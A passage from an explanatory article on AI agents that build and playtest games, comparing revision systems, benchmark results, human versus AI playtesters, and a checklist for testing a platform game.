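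RSIGame gained 14.3 points on the GPT-5.5 games for a similar cost, so how the testing is organised seems to matter a great deal. One agent chooses which part of the game to explore next and another plays it. A third changes the code, and a fourth plays the new build to check whether the problem is gone and whether anything else has broken. They share a checklist that grows as they find problems. The system also keeps the best version so far, in case a later one is worse. These results come from RSIGame's developers, who also ran the rival system. Part of the gain is in appearance, since the art score rose by 19.9 points and the mechanics score by 13.9.

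Keeping the best version is sensible because many revisions fail. When Wu and colleagues collected examples for training a model, they kept an improvement round only if playing the new build confirmed the change and showed that nothing had stopped working. Of 4,003 candidate rounds, 2,013 qualified. Newer systems also allow for failed revisions. *GameAnything* (2026) describes one that lists any requirement that used to pass but now fails, so that it can be rechecked. The system in *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) plans several groups of playtests and allows up to three repair rounds for each.

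In *Recursive Game Creator*, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from a baseline of 71.26 to 72.70, 75.35 and 77.89 after one, two and three rounds of playtesting and revision. Their playtester writes small programs that play the game, so it can run many games quickly without a model choosing every move. A reviewer then compares the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

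Action games' average score fell from 73.33 in the baseline to 67.96 in the first round, then rose to 70.33 in the second and 77.62 in the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that controls, collisions and combat affect one another, so a change to one takes several rounds to settle. That is plausible, but the baseline games appear to be a separate set, so the drop may just mean that the games used in the three rounds started out weaker.

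Revision can also substitute for a better or more expensive model. In the same tests, another revision system raised GPT-5.5's score from 49.58 to 71.52 in three rounds, about what GPT-6 Astra scored without a revision system. On GameASG-Bench, GPT-6 Astra produced 25 complete games out of 47 with Recursive Game Creator, up from 9. At its highest effort setting, the same model produced 26 without outside revision.

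Precise feedback helps more than a general request to improve the game. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 long design documents. After two rounds of revising the same first builds, agents that were told which requirements had failed scored 10.9% higher than agents that reviewed their own work. The feedback and the score were based on the same list of requirements, so the test favoured the agents that received the feedback.

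Lee and colleagues also found an example of why the feedback has to come from play. In the card game Siege Deck 2D, a player with a full deck should have to remove a card to take a reward. The evaluator that read the code gave this rule full marks, but in play the player got the reward and no card left the deck.

### A critic that can't read the code

*Game-Creation-Agents*, the Tencent system whose own checks blocked the Gold Miner game, divides the work among eight agents. Only one agent may change each kind of file, and any problem goes back to the agent that owns the file. The system labels every test result with the build it came from and rejects results from older builds. Otherwise an agent could break the restart button while repairing the door and still cite a restart test that passed before the repair.

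The last agent is a critic that decides whether the game is ready. It sees recordings, screenshots and test results but never the code, so it gives no credit for a rule that is written correctly but never runs.

The Tencent team compared 20 of its games with 20 that OpenGame had built from the same prompts. Automatic tests operated the games through the screen to score mechanics and depth, and GPT-5.6 scored the visuals. Ten people played every pair without knowing which system had made which game, and rated each game from 1 to 5.

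| | Automated score, Tencent | Automated score, OpenGame | Human rating, Tencent | Human rating, OpenGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core mechanics | 0.852 | 0.655 | 3.40 | 3.16 |
| Content depth | 0.712 | 0.651 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Functional visuals | 0.711 | 0.667 | 3.33 | 3.29 |
| Art and presentation | 0.797 | 0.827 | 3.57 | 3.03 |

Tencent's system had much better mechanics but slightly worse art by the automated scores, so looks and function don't always improve together. The art result is weak, because the difference is only 0.03, scores varied by more than that from game to game, and human players preferred Tencent's art by 0.54 points, the biggest gap in their ratings.

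The difference in mechanics was also much smaller in the players' judgments than in the automatic tests. Perhaps the players seldom reached the broken rules in OpenGame's games, or didn't mind them. Overall they preferred Tencent's game in 86 of 200 comparisons and OpenGame's in 55, with no preference in the other 59.

These results don't show which part of the system helps, because the team didn't test a version without the critic or with fewer agents. The team also chose the 20 tasks from a pool of 32, partly by requiring that both systems had produced a game, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often either system fails to produce one.

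### People as playtesters

Huang and colleagues replaced the playtesting agent with five computer science students for the 50 games in the middle group, which had gained 10 to 15 points. The students played the builds and wrote reports, and the game agent revised the games as before. The games scored higher with human reports in every round. The gap was widest in the later rounds, because the students were still finding subtle problems with how the games responded and the playtesting agent no longer was.

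Human testers also find things to fix or improve after automatic tests have passed. For *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 small games for comparing AI players with human ones. A model wrote test scripts for each game and repaired the game until every test passed. A researcher then played it, typed what was wrong or could be better, and had the model revise it, repeating this until satisfied. These revisions took an average of 4.7 steps per game, at about two minutes a step.

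Nine or ten minutes of a person's time is very little for a playable game. The 4.7 steps aren't a count of missed defects, since some of the feedback asked for improvements rather than repairs. The researchers also knew what they wanted from the games, which a stranger wouldn't. Afterwards, 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes a game, and rated them 52.4 out of 100 for fun on average. Ying and colleagues didn't collect ratings before the revisions, so it's unknown how much the revisions added.

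In the Vienna bachelor's thesis *AI-Driven Game Development with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Popp (2025) tried two ways of making a 3D building game with bricks that snap together. One was to describe the whole game in a single long prompt. The resulting program wouldn't start, and when Popp reported an error to the model, the fix often caused another. When the game finally ran, bricks flew apart or collapsed for no apparent reason.

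Popp then started again with a plain floor and a movable camera and added one feature at a time, testing each before asking for the next. When the bricks snapped into place half a unit off the grid, a single prompt describing the offset fixed it. The game was playable after 585 prompts.

The errors were concentrated in the game's own rules. Only 5.3% of the prompts about the interface led to an error, compared with 18.8% (3 of 16) of those about advanced brick placement and 18.5% (5 of 27) of those about system features. The last two percentages are rough because they come from so few prompts.

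The thesis doesn't prove that many small prompts beat one large one for the same effort, because the stepwise version took far more work, and Popp made its 3D models by hand and dropped the requirement that unstable buildings should topple. One person made one game with one model, which couldn't run its own code and is now well out of date. Willison's tree game, built from a two-sentence prompt, shows that small steps are no longer always necessary. Still, when something broke, the cause was almost always in the last thing Popp had added, an advantage of her method that doesn't depend on the model.

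### A test plan for the platform game

Someone with a first pass of the platform game can check most of it in an afternoon. The first step is to write down what the game should do, including answers to open questions such as whether coins come back after a death. The following six tests cover the defects and exploits that a normal playthrough tends to miss.

| Test | What to do | What it would reveal |
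|---|---|---|
| No input | Start a game and leave the keyboard alone for several minutes | A lift that wins the level by itself, or a character that sinks through the floor |
| Repeated restarts | Restart ten times in mid-jump, then after a win and after a loss | Extra game loops, or a score, coin or door that doesn't reset |
| Repeated collection | Take the easy coin, leave the room and come back, then try again after a death | Coins that pay more than once |
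| Interrupted actions | Switch to another tab while holding an arrow key; press restart while touching the spikes; reach the door while losing the last life | A character that keeps running by itself, a life missing from the new game, or a win and a loss at once |
| Long session | Play forty rounds without reloading the page | A game that gradually slows down or uses more and more memory |
| A stranger | Hand over the game without explaining it | Unclear controls, an open door that nobody notices, or boredom |

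Repetition makes some defects much easier to see. With the restart bug described earlier, one restart doubles the character's speed, and a tester might wonder whether it was always that fast. Ten restarts leave eleven loops running, so the character moves at 2,640 pixels a second instead of 240.

People are most likely to skip the long session, and automatic checks can skip it too. *Game-Creation-Agents* has a check for growing memory use, but by default the check records only 30 seconds of play. A game that leaks a little memory at each restart would probably pass.

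A coding agent can run the first five tests and turn them into scripts to reuse after every repair. It needs the list of tests, because an agent told only to test the game may stop at the first victory, as Play2Code's playtester was allowed to. Even if the agent finds no bugs, the game may still have some. The best AI tester in Jiang and colleagues' study missed more than half of the known bugs.

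### What agents judge poorly

AI agents that playtest games are weak at precise timing. Before building Play2Code, Huang and colleagues had agents and people play 118 levels from 20 games. On platform games, the best agent passed 66% of the levels within ten attempts, while people passed 87%. When an agent keeps missing a jump, it can be impossible to tell whether the gap is too wide or the agent reacts too slowly. A program that reads the character's position directly can show whether the jump is possible, but not whether it feels good.

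Agents also comment on different things when they playtest. GPT-5.4 mostly reported bugs and unresponsive controls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 commented about as much on pacing and difficulty. Nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. Kimi's games also gained the least from playtesting, 11.4 points over OpenGame compared with about 16 for the other two. The focus on appearance may have contributed, but Kimi was also the weakest builder.

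Agents are least reliable on whether a game is fun, partly because people don't agree on the answer. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared ratings from people and models for 121 games. Some games split people into those who expected to enjoy them and those who didn't, and most models failed to predict the split. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a study with 14 participants in which people and AI players agreed on the better game in two of three pairs. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a rate of agreement, but an agent's preference is not a safe substitute for a player's.

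Chen and colleagues report that average playtime, seemingly a more objective measure, rose from 1.5 minutes after the first round of revision to 12.4 after the third, and that experts' scores for playability rose from 1 to 7 out of 10. They don't give the number of experts. They warn that a long session can mean the player was stuck, and that a program's playtime doesn't show whether a person would enjoy the game.

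For now, the person who asked for the game usually supplies this judgment. In November, abagames's *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5* described the basic method as asking for a game and then saying "I don't like this part, fix it." Opus 5.5 can fix the part, but someone has to play the game to know which part they don't like.
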